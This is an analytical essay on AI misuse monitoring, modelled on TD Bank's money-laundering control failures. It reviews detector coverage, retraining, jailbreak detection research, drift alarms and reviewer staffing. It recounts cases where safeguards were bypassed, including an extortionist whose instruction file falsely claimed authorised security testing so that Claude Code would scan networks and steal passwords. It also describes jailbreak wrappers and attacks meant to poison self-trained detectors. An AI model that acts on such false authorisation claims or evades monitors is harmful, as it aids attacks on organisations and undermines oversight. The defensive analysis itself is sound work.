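It also couldn't handle the alerts it already had. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review, and staff dealt with fewer than 60% of alerts within the target time. When a senior executive raised concerns the following year, the head of the global programme proposed to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank cleared this backlog in 2020, partly by hiring, but its investigators were now asking to close more accounts than the closure team could process. Customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5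 billion between 2018 and 2021.

A bank with a backlog has a strong incentive not to widen its monitoring. TD Bank's managers approved changes to the scenarios for high-risk countries only if the changes would not increase the number of false alerts. Staff could therefore remove a country that had become safer but not add one that had become more dangerous. A review of the cash machine scenarios found that including every high-risk country would raise monthly alerts by more than 250%. The reviewers sensibly suggested updating the list and adjusting another setting to limit the increase.

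From 2018 to 2022, the bank tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios. But below-threshold testing samples cases that scored just too low for an alert, so even thorough testing would have missed the ACH transfers, which had no score at all.

A comparison of the old system with its replacement exposed the gap. In August 2023 a senior manager reacted to the results: "WOW, there is a significant difference especially for monetary instruments and wires!" According to one presentation, the additional coverage came to $220 billion of transactions a month. Executives saw at least four such presentations by February 2024. The bank estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts. It didn't tell its regulators or start to fix the problem until one of the regulators found out.

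Full coverage would not have prevented all the laundering. One network, led by Da Ying Sze, moved about $470 million through the bank, much of it in cash that he carried into branches. The scenarios that the bank had switched off in 2011 might have caught some of this. But reports in 2020 had already singled out the network's companies, and several branch managers had complained. The reports went to only one executive, who didn't read them carefully because she assumed that colleagues were getting them too.

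FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and imposed an independent monitor for four years. The bank must also pay for a review of its old transactions to find those it should have reported. Its penalties under the plea agreement came to $1.8 billion.

### Zelle and the wire scenarios

TD Bank's failure with Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, was subtler, because the bank did eventually connect the product to its monitor. Staff identified laundering risks before the bank began offering Zelle in April 2017, and later asked for scenarios suited to it. From 2017 to 2023, customers made about 300 million Zelle transactions worth more than $75 billion, an average of roughly $250 each.

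In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers, which are usually much larger than Zelle payments. The scenarios raised an alert when a personal customer received about $10,000, or sent about $9,000, within five business days. But Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days.

A customer who sent the maximum for four days in a row would reach $10,000 and trigger an alert, but then couldn't send anything more for weeks. Someone who sent $330 every day would move $9,900 in 30 days without coming near $9,000 in any week. Twenty such accounts could move $198,000 a month without triggering an alert. The Justice Department concludes that the scenarios looked for activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". That is slightly overstated, since a customer could send the maximum four days in a row, but the bank itself expected fewer than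 ten alerts a month.

In July 2021 the bank's executives nevertheless told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, that they were conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, and a reviewer whose checklist covered only whether a scenario included Zelle would have reached the same conclusion. In 2023 the bank added Zelle to five more scenarios, with limits of $50,000 to $150,000.

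The bank took much longer to introduce a suitable scenario. In August 2020 it dropped a plan to add Zelle to some of its terrorist financing scenarios because the change would have produced too many alerts. Two months later, staff requested a new scenario for frequent small payments. It went live in February 2023, nearly six years after Zelle launched. In the meantime, managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

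Because of the delay, the system raised no alerts on activity that an analyst was investigating in May 2021 as possible human trafficking. Many of the accounts used Zelle or similar services. An employee had noticed the activity and reported it by hand.

### New kinds of misuse at AI companies

AI companies have quickly expanded their published lists of misuse. According to the database entry for The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), Anthropic's March 2025 report covered influence operations, malware, recruitment fraud and credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on many accounts). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from that August, covered extortion, ransomware, romance scams and North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. By September 2026, Anthropic also had cases involving surveillance,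 biology, conventional weapons and distillation. OpenAI's list grew too. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) dates the company's first reports on scam networks to about a year earlier.

These lists include only what the companies found and chose to publish, so a new heading doesn't prove that a new kind of misuse has begun. Anthropic says its cases are notable and novel rather than typical of misuse. Investigators also tend to find more of whatever they have started looking for.

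The companies have also tightened some of their written rules and relaxed others. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a policy with more detailed prohibitions on attacking computers and networks, prompted by the growth of AI agents. The same policy relaxed its broad restrictions on political campaign content. The monitor must be updated for each of these changes. When a company relaxes a ban, a detector built for the old rule will keep flagging people whose use is now allowed.

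A rule can also exist for some time before there is a good way to detect violations of it. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons development when a group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. Outsiders can't easily tell how much misuse of this kind went unnoticed before then.

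### Four gaps in Anthropic's coverage

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases that got past its safeguards, and each had a different cause.

In one, two units linked to Iranian security agencies wanted to monitor Iranians. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests to build surveillance software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. A detector designed to catch someone compiling a file on a dissident can easily miss someone writing software to compile thousands of such files.

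The second gap was deliberate. Two researchers redesigned toxins and venoms with little interference from Anthropic's biology classifier, which Anthropic had built to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers were instead working on new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

Another researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only two weaker models with lighter safeguards. When Anthropic retired one, the researcher moved to the other. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. That estimate makes the lighter safeguards easier to defend, but Anthropic also chose those safeguards.

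The last gap concerned access. A platform serving dozens of life scientists reached Claude through a service that retained no data, so investigators couldn't review the content of their work later. The biology classifier runs during the conversation, so it still blocked their requests for help with making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform's developers also began sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developers regained access within days.

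Leaving a gap in monitoring can be reasonable, as it may have been for the weaker models. But TD Bank had no record that anyone had considered the risk of ACH transfers and accepted it. Anthropic has published at least some of its reasons for leaving a gap, so others can argue with them.

### A new capability as a new product

When a company gives an AI model the ability to run programs or use other tools, it is in much the same position as TD Bank was when it launched Zelle. Detectors built for the old product may technically cover the new one but look for the wrong thing.

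In the extortion case from August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that Claude Code read as it worked, rather than asking for help one question at a time. In it, the criminal claimed that the attacks were authorised security tests. Claude Code then scanned networks, stole passwords and sorted through the stolen data. Many of those steps would look normal in a real security test. Anthropic began developing a classifier for this type of activity in response to the case, after the criminal had already used Claude Code in the attacks.

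The use of stored instructions has since spread. Several influence operations in the 2026 report kept their political doctrine, lists of forbidden words and advice on avoiding detection in memory files, and reused them over hundreds of sessions. If a detector processes only what the user types, its input may be just an instruction to write today's articles. It also needs access to the memory files and the model's actions.

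After TD Bank's failures, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) imposed a stricter procedure for launches. Before adding any product with a medium or high risk of money laundering, the bank must evaluate the risk, make sure it has adequate controls, and get written confirmation that the OCC does not object. This is a penalty for one bank and would be a heavy burden if applied to all. But an AI company could adopt the first two steps voluntarily, and let its misuse team delay a launch until test cases of the relevant harms raise alerts in the new product.

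The comparison with banks is weaker in one respect, because an AI product can become more dangerous without a launch like Zelle's if the company upgrades the model behind it. In 2026 Anthropic tested its models on simulated weapons engineering and on locating people from scraps of information, and found consistent progress. A gap that was acceptable with last year's model may not be acceptable now, so every new model should prompt the same review as a new product.

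### A coverage map

A company can keep track of all this in a table with harm categories down the side and products along the top. Each cell names a detector, a person or team responsible for it, and the date of its last test. Here is part of one for an invented company in December 2026:

| | Chat | Coding agent | Access without stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Conversation detector; fraud team; 3 November 2026 | Conversation detector; fraud team; never tested here | Live detector; fraud team; 3 November 2026 |
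| Cyberattacks | Request detector; cyber team; 10 November 2026 | Session detector; cyber team; 10 November 2026 | Live detector; no owner; 2 February 2026 |
| Surveillance | Profiling detector; policy team; 20 October 2026 | None | None |
| Toxin design | Left out by decision; biology team; review due March 2027 | Left out by decision; biology team; review due March 2027 | Left out by decision; biology team; review due March 2027 |

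The missing surveillance detectors leave a gap like the one TD Bank left by not monitoring ACH transfers. The fraud detector on the coding agent is more like the bank's monitoring of Zelle, because it is connected but nobody knows whether it can catch anything there. If a detector has no owner, everyone may assume somebody else is reading its reports, as happened with the reports about Sze's companies.

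To build the map, the company would need to do the following:

1. List its products from billing and traffic records. The monitor's own records are no use for this, because they leave out whatever the monitor doesn't receive.
2. Compare the total traffic of each product with the traffic that reaches each detector. At TD Bank, this would have shown that 92% of transactions were missing.
3. Write down what each harm would look like in each product. Fraud in a chat may be a request for a fake letter from a bank, while in a coding agent it may be a program that sends thousands of them.
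4. Send realistic test cases through the actual product and check that an alert reaches a reviewer.
5. Record every decision to leave a cell empty, with the reason, the person who made it and a date for reconsidering it.

The second step would also catch labelling errors. In July 2023 TD Bank discovered that it had coded some international wires as domestic, including about 7% of outgoing international wires the month before. The bank thought the error might be ten years old. Its scenarios for high-risk countries were running, but they couldn't detect these payments.

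A map of seven harm categories across eight products has 56 cells, and each new product adds seven more. Most companies would have to start with the cells where misuse could do the most damage. Traffic volume is a poor guide to potential damage, because a tiny share of traffic may contain the worst cases.

Anthropic has done part of this work for cyberattacks. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and expanded its detection to cover high-risk behaviour that the analysis revealed. This is a good way to improve coverage of a known harm, but it can't reveal a harm or product where Anthropic catches nobody, because it only examines accounts that Anthropic had already caught.

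To catch a new kind of harm, a company needs ways of finding misuse that don't depend on its existing categories. In its March 2025 investigations, Anthropic relied partly on its analysis of conversation summaries. It also gets leads from partners and public sources, and at least two of the influence operations in the 2026 report were discovered through outside tips.

### The case against adding more categories

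If gaps are so dangerous, a company might want a detector for every harm that anyone can think of. The most obvious objection is the number of false alerts. Suppose a service has a million harmless conversations a day, and each detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them. One detector produces 5,000 false alerts. With ten detectors whose mistakes are unrelated, the share of harmless conversations that at least one detector flags is

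1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%

or about 49,000 a day. In practice the detectors would often flag the same conversations, so the total would probably be lower. But rare harms make the problem worse. If the tenth category occurs ten times a day and its detector catches eight of those cases, reviewers will see about 625 false alerts for each real one. TD Bank's fear of more alerts was not imaginary, even though its response to that fear was indefensible.

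Some harms are also hard to define in a way that a detector can use. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods for Russian defence customers through other countries. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which are routine in purchasing departments everywhere. A detector broad enough to catch each of those requests on its own would flag a lot of ordinary trade. In biology, Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't separate helpful from harmful work at this level, because it can't reliably identify the user's intent.

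Anthropic proposes to rely more on who the users are and to keep enough data to investigate misuse. This raises a third objection, that wider coverage means wider surveillance. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search may well have been justified, since some of the work could also have had harmful uses, but it meant examining many scientists whose only connection with misuse was their employer. A company that applied the same method to fraud or political manipulation would examine far more people.

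Anthropic argues that distillation spreads dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards, but preventing it also protects Anthropic's business. Since companies choose which harms to monitor, they may find it easier to justify detectors for harms to themselves than for harms to others.

A new category is therefore easiest to defend when the harm is severe, a detector can recognise its signs, and reviewers have time to act on the alerts. If the signs are too weak, checking users before granting them access to the most dangerous capabilities may work better than reading everyone's conversations. Companies should also drop categories that are no longer worth monitoring, but they should make a named person responsible for each decision and set a date to review it. TD Bank meant to switch off its cash scenarios only while it recalibrated them, but they stayed off for about eleven years.

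## How should a detector be updated?

A company that finds a weakness in a detector can change a threshold or rule, or retrain the detector on cases labelled by people or by the detector itself. If the detector is a general language model that reads a written policy, the company can also rewrite the policy.

| Update | Speed | Main cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a threshold or rule | Minutes to hours | More false alerts | Misuse that scores close to zero still gets through; offenders reword their requests to avoid a rule |
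| Retrain on human labels | Days to months | Reviewers' time | Labels come late, and mostly cover what the old detector flagged |
| Retrain on the detector's own labels | Hours to days | Computing | The detector learns from its own mistakes |
| Rewrite the policy | Hours | A large model has to read every case | The model misapplies long or unfamiliar rules |

These speeds are rough and leave out testing, which can take longer than the change itself.

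### Thresholds and rules

The detector from the earlier example raises 10,000 alerts a day, 800 of them real. Lowering its threshold might add 6,000 alerts, of which 60 are real. The company should weigh the reviewers' time against the 1% precision of the added alerts, rather than the fall in overall precision from 8% to 5.4%. No reasonable threshold will catch a new kind of attack that the detector scores as almost certainly harmless.

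A new rule can be more precise. If a jailbreak is spreading on a forum, the company can flag the jailbreak's distinctive phrases the same day, and the rule will work until people rephrase it. Such rules should have expiry dates, or the company will collect hundreds and forget what they were for.

A detector's design also affects how easily a company can make small changes to it. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper from August 2026, compares one general model with a set of smaller models that each detect a single laundering risk. With separate models, a bank can set a lower threshold for the most serious risks and rebuild a weak model without touching the others. However, separate models may miss a customer who shows moderate signs of two risks, and a large set of models is hard to maintain.

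### Retraining on human labels

Fresh human labels are the most reliable data for retraining, but they are scarce. If reviewers can label only a few hundred cases, the company has to choose which ones.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested one way to choose examples for retraining a detector of toxic online comments. They retrained it on 800 labelled comments: 35% were toxic comments it was likely to miss, 25% were likely misses that attacked people's identity, 25% were harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% were the comments it was least sure about.

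On later comments from the same collection, recall rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. The published accuracy figures imply that the false positive rate stayed near 21%, so the detector improved without flagging more harmless comments. On a harder dataset of hate speech collected to expose detectors' weaknesses, recall rose from 71% to 85%, but the implied false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. Much of that gain came from flagging more content, whether or not it was hateful. The researchers reset the threshold for the updated detector but not for the old one, so a threshold change alone might have achieved part of the gain.

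The selected comments also appeared to work better than 800 random ones, which gave a recall of 85.0% on the later comments. That comparison is doubtful because the paper describes the test sets as identical, but its figures for recall and the share of missed comments are consistent only if half of the test comments were toxic in one case and a third in the other.

Dutch banks retrain their models on a schedule and whenever performance drops, and they redesign a model if retraining doesn't restore its performance. The white paper suggests a yearly refresh even without signs of drift, which would be far too slow to keep up with jailbreaks. It also describes fully automatic retraining as rarely practical, because labels arrive late and retraining can't guarantee that the model still covers every risk.

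### Retraining on the detector's own labels

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic retraining worked surprisingly well for detecting universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is text, such as an instruction to play a character with no rules, that can be added to almost any harmful request.

Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from real conversations. The jailbreaks are also real, but the researchers had to model when people used most of them. They started from 76 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten at random. Half the time, a jailbreak's chance of selection depended on its total votes, to imitate novices who use well-known jailbreaks. Otherwise, it depended on how fast its votes were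 rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 examples, and another 900 came mainly from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers added a harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one.

The researchers trained a small language model on the first month's prompts, which humans had labelled. Every week after that, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to all the earlier data and trained the next version. For comparison, they also trained one detector on correct labels every week and left another unchanged.

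| Detector | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks that the unchanged detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The self-trained detector missed 0.3% in the last month, even when the researchers retrained it only once a month. At the stricter setting, the unchanged detector missed about 42 jailbreaks in 1,000 over the whole period, and the self-trained detector missed about 3.

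A detector can improve by training on its own labels when each new jailbreak borrows heavily from older ones. The detector recognises the new version, though with less confidence, and training on that example makes the next variation easier to recognise. If a new jailbreak differs too much from the old ones, retraining can make detection worse, as in the earlier example of missed attempts labelled harmless.

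The method's performance also depended on how the researchers set it up. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, self-training could not get the false positive rate down to 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, its recall was 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for human labels. When they also retrained only every two months, recall fell to 95.5%, the same as with no retraining.

To use less computing power, they tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below that of the detector that was never retrained. With the least certain tenth, it fell to 96.8%. Xin and colleagues also concentrated on difficult cases, but had the correct labels. A detector makes most of its mistakes on the cases it is least certain about, so a company that wants to train on those cases should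 pay people to label them.

These results are strong evidence that self-training can follow gradual change. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a live service, because most of the attacks reused the same 76 jailbreaks. Once the detector had detected one, later copies were easy to identify.

### Testing what a prompt unlocks

Piet and colleagues also built a second system to find jailbreaks that look nothing like the old ones. It tests what a prompt does to a model:

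1. Software checks the model's answer to the user, and continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the suspected jailbreak and the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapper, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model that would normally refuse them.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the wrapper a jailbreak.

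The last step counts kinds of harm because some prompts produce the same harmful answer whatever request they contain. A long violent story, for example, may lead to ten violent continuations, which would count as one kind of harm. The system would therefore not classify the story as a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the second system caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector did better on both measures. But the researchers then tried two families of software-generated attacks that were not in the training data. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the second system caught 79% of one family and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

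The two methods therefore work well together. Analysts can review what the slower system finds and add it to the detector's training data. When the researchers let the slower system correct the detector's misses without review, recall rose from 99.8% to 99.9%. But the false positive rate also rose, from 1% to 1.1%, which adds 1,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

This approach suits jailbreaks because software can test their effect. It would do little against someone who splits a cyberattack into innocent-looking programming tasks, because those requests contain no wrapper to extract.

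### Attackers who adapt and policies that change

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, or at least don't write jailbreaks to get past it, though real attackers often do. An attacker who knew that a detector was training on its own labels could send it a long series of slightly altered requests, hoping that it would mislabel some and learn from the mistakes. The experiments don't show how well self-training would work under such an attack.

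The researchers also assume that the right label for a prompt never changes (P(*y*|*x*) is fixed, though P(*x*) may change). A policy revision breaks this assumption. If a company starts to allow political campaign leaflets, for example, a self-trained detector will add new leaflets to its training data as misuse, so every retraining reinforces the rule the company dropped.

Human labels solve only part of this problem. If the company has forty weeks of labels under the old policy and one week under the new one, about 98% of the training examples about leaflets will still have the old label, and somebody has to relabel or delete them.

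A small change in a policy's wording can change whether an action violates it. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to perform a forbidden operation and fails. The agent has broken the policy if it forbids attempting the operation, but not if it forbids only completing it. The record is identical in both cases, so a detector that doesn't take the policy as input can't distinguish them.

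### Can a general model do a detector's job?

A company can update a detector by rewriting its policy only if a general model can judge misuse at least as well as a specialised one. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared the two in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using BELLS, a benchmark of 990 plainly worded prompts, from harmless to harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. They tested five specialist products and asked general models whether each prompt was harmful.

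| System | Harmful requests in plain words caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialist, built on GPT-3.5) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (specialist) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialist) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (specialist) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

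(The paper's summary appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. The order here matches its breakdown by type of harm.)

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised requests but almost none of the same kind of request in plain words. It had learned to recognize jailbreaks without learning what makes a request harmful. The comparison is a little unfair to Prompt Guard, which its makers trained to find jailbreaks, but a customer who relied on Prompt Guard alone would still have missed nearly every direct request. All the general models in the test are now old, and the specialist products may have changed since.

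The general models did badly on some subjects. GPT-4 caught every request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only 30% of requests for expert advice. The researchers asked the models whether prompts were harmful without giving them a policy, which left them without a definition of harm to apply. A written policy should help most in categories like expert advice, where what counts as harmful depends on the definition.

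### Rewriting the policy

Several developers now offer detectors that read a policy together with each case. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer changes what the models look for by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies that developers can paste in.

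OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's own test, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. The test required models to apply several policies at once and gave credit only if they were right about all of them. OpenAI also acknowledged, as the trade publication TechInformed reported, that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models may be too slow and expensive to run on all traffic.

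A much harder test gave worse results. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and asked models to list every rule the chatbot had broken. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest policies have about 33 rules and use invented concepts, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

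| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures understate GPT-5.5's accuracy on individual rules, because a single mistake makes the whole list count as wrong. If a model judges each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the full list right in 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52% of cases. GPT-5.5's results correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule on the two easier levels and 94% on the hardest. Often a monitor only has to detect whether somebody broke a serious rule. But even a 4% error rate per rule would produce a very large number of mistakes on a large service. GPT-5.5 also refused to judge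 7.9% of the cases, which Zhang and colleagues left out of the scores. A monitor can't skip such cases, so a second model or a person has to judge them.

Some of the errors suggest how to write better policies. Models flagged a chatbot for making a forbidden statement when it was only quoting or rejecting one. They also applied exceptions because of a single phrase, even though the context ruled them out. Asking about one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard's score on exceptions and conditions from 2.0% to 42.3%. But with 29 rules, a million conversations would require 29 million judgements. A company could reduce that number by using a smaller detector to choose which conversations go to the larger model, though any the smaller one missed would never be checked by the larger one.

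Developers can also train smaller models specifically to apply policies. Feng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of examples in which they changed either the policy or the agent's behaviour, so that the right answer changed. The model judged 89.3% of their test cases correctly. A model of the same size that used fixed categories of harm caught only 27% of the violations. On DynaBench, another group's test, Feng and colleagues' model scored 71.8%, while that group's own model, DynaGuard, scored 80.1%. DynaGuard scored 64.1% on Feng and colleagues' test. Each model scored higher on its own developers' test, so a company should expect a lower score on its own policies and should measure it before relying on either model.

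A few labelled examples can help a detector apply a written rule much better. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a detector that stores policies in a memory. When its developers added a new set of policies without any examples, the detector was 92% as good at detecting violations as a version trained on those policies from the start. It was poor at identifying which policy someone had broken, but 50 examples per policy raised its performance on that task to 93% of the fully trained version's.

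Anthropic's constitutional classifiers combine written rules with retraining. According to Mariaccia and colleagues, a language model generates artificial examples from the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. A company that works this way can generate new examples after changing a rule, without waiting for examples from real offenders. Retraining takes longer than editing a prompt, but the classifier doesn't have to process a long policy each time it runs. Mariaccia and colleagues had no access to the classifiers and could not test them.

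### Drift alarms

A company can retrain on a schedule, but it would also like to know when something has changed. The batch tests described earlier can serve as drift alarms. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a simple version that looks only at the detector's scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = the largest difference, over all scores *s*, between the share of recent scores at or below *s* and the share of reference scores at or below *s*

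For instance, suppose 95% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2, but only 75% of the last 100 scores are. If the difference is no larger at any other score, *D* is 0.20. The alarm goes off when *D* exceeds a threshold that the company sets by running the test on ordinary traffic.

Leong ran 800 simulations with four detectors. In each, 500 harmless prompts were followed by 300 prompts of another kind, mostly harmful ones. The alarm eventually went off in all 800. In 86.8% of them, it went off only after the change and did not go off in a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm went off about 40 prompts after the change on average.

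Real changes are seldom so sudden. When Leong mixed altered prompts into otherwise normal traffic, this alarm detected them 80% of the time only once they made up about 20% of the total. A method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% in a simulation, but took about 930 prompts. In the earlier example, misuse made up 0.1% of conversations, so it could increase tenfold, to 1%, and still be well below both levels.

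Variety in harmless prompts also sets off alarms. When Leong used harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after recalibration on similar traffic. CUSUM raised false alarms almost every time in one run, but its false alarm rate barely changed in another.

An alarm based on scores has a more basic weakness, because an attack that gets a harmless score looks like harmless traffic. Leong tested this with 22 prompts that had fooled one of the detectors. The alarm on that detector's scores missed them in 38 of 40 trials, although there may have been too few prompts to set it off anyway.

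Alarms for particular risks can catch changes that a general alarm misses. Xin and colleagues compared the two kinds on comments from a later period. The general alarm, which measured overall change in the text, reached only 0.08, below its threshold of 0.30. But one narrower alarm went off because the share of comments that attacked people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and another went off because the share of all comments that were toxic and missed by the detector had risen by 1.2 points. The general alarm's threshold was probably too high, because the alarm did not go off even when the researchers switched to a completely different dataset. The two narrower alarms also relied on human labels, so a company would need a steady supply of reviewed cases to run them.

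Leong tested a way to correct a detector after an alarm. The method uses old labelled cases to determine when the detector is too uncertain to give a single answer, and it is meant to include the right label among the possible answers 90% of the time. After an alarm, it gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new traffic. For three of the four detectors, the new traffic looked so different that every old case got the same minimum weight, and the correction did almost nothing. On paraphrased harmful prompts, one detector's possible answers included the right label 19% of the time, down from 91.5%, and the correction raised that by half a percentage point. Simplifying the data first solved the problem for two detectors, but Leong checked this on only one kind of change.

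It is therefore sensible to follow the Dutch Banking Association's advice and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that something is wrong. An analyst should look at a sample of the new traffic before anyone retrains the detector, because the cause may be a product launch, a broken data feed or a new kind of attack, and each needs a different response.

### Releasing a new version

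A detector that is better on average can be worse at finding the most serious misuse. Suppose a company replays 2,000 confirmed cases through an old and a new version:

| | Cases | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 1,350 (90%) |
| Cyberattacks | 450 | 360 (80%) | 378 (84%) |
| Weapons | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,605 (80%) | 1,758 (88%) |

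Overall recall improves by almost eight percentage points, but the new version misses 20 of the 50 weapons cases, while the old one missed 5. The company should fix this drop before release or keep using the old detector for weapons.

The replayed cases should come from user reports, outside tips and random reviews as well as old alerts. If they all came from old alerts, the old version would score 100% by definition, and the new one could at best match it. For similar reasons, the Dutch white paper rejects the standard it calls "no SAR left behind", under which a new system must find everything that led to a report under the old one. A bank should instead show a net improvement and check the results for each risk. An AI company could accept some lost cases in a low-risk category on the same basis, but should be much stricter about weapons.

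The company should also run both versions on live conversations, with only the old one taking action, because replaying old cases can't show how the new version handles today's traffic. Suppose the old version flags 10,000 conversations a day and the new one flags 9,000, with 7,000 flagged by both. Reviewers can concentrate on the conversations that only one version flagged. If they sample 200 of the 3,000 that only the old version flagged and find 6 real cases, the company would lose about 90 real cases a day by switching. If they sample 200 of the 2,000 that only the new version flagged and find 30, it would gain about 300. These estimates are uncertain (roughly 40 to 190 lost and 210 to 410 gained), but the new version finds more real cases even at the unfavourable end of both ranges. This comparison doesn't measure misuse that both versions miss.

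The Dutch white paper says a parallel run is not necessary by default, and warns against long ones. Its main advice is to agree beforehand on what evidence will be enough, so that nobody can keep asking for another month of results. For an AI company, a short parallel run should usually be worthwhile, because the new version can run in the background and reviewers need to read only the few hundred cases where the two versions disagree.

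A full procedure could look like this:

1. Write down the minimum acceptable result for each harm category, the end date of the test and the person who will decide.
2. Replay old cases, including harmless ones that earlier versions wrongly flagged.
3. Run both versions on the same live traffic and review a sample of the disagreements.
4. Let the new version act on a small share of traffic, and increase that share in stages.
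5. Keep the old version, with its thresholds and policy text, ready to switch back on, and record which version made each decision.

A one-line change to a policy needs the same checks as a retrained model, because it can alter thousands of decisions. Retraining can shift a detector's scores, so a threshold of 0.8 may no longer produce the same number of alerts. The company should therefore test the detector and its threshold together.

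If a rule is urgent, the company can release it after a quick replay, give it an expiry date and complete the other checks while it runs.

The company must also keep making updates while it moves to a new system, rather than freeze them as TD Bank did. If it adds each urgent rule to both systems on the same day and records the date, it can still compare the two systems. If the old system can't run a new rule, people should search by hand for the misuse the rule is meant to catch until the new system takes over.

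## How many reviewers does a monitor need, and what happens when there are too few?

A company can use a replay or a parallel run to estimate how many alerts a new detector will raise. It then needs enough people to read them.

### Counting reviewers

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is just under 1%. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 1,680 hours of work a day, or 210 people working eight hours each. In general,

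reviewers = (true alerts + false alerts) × minutes per alert ÷ minutes each reviewer works

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 210 |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 23 |

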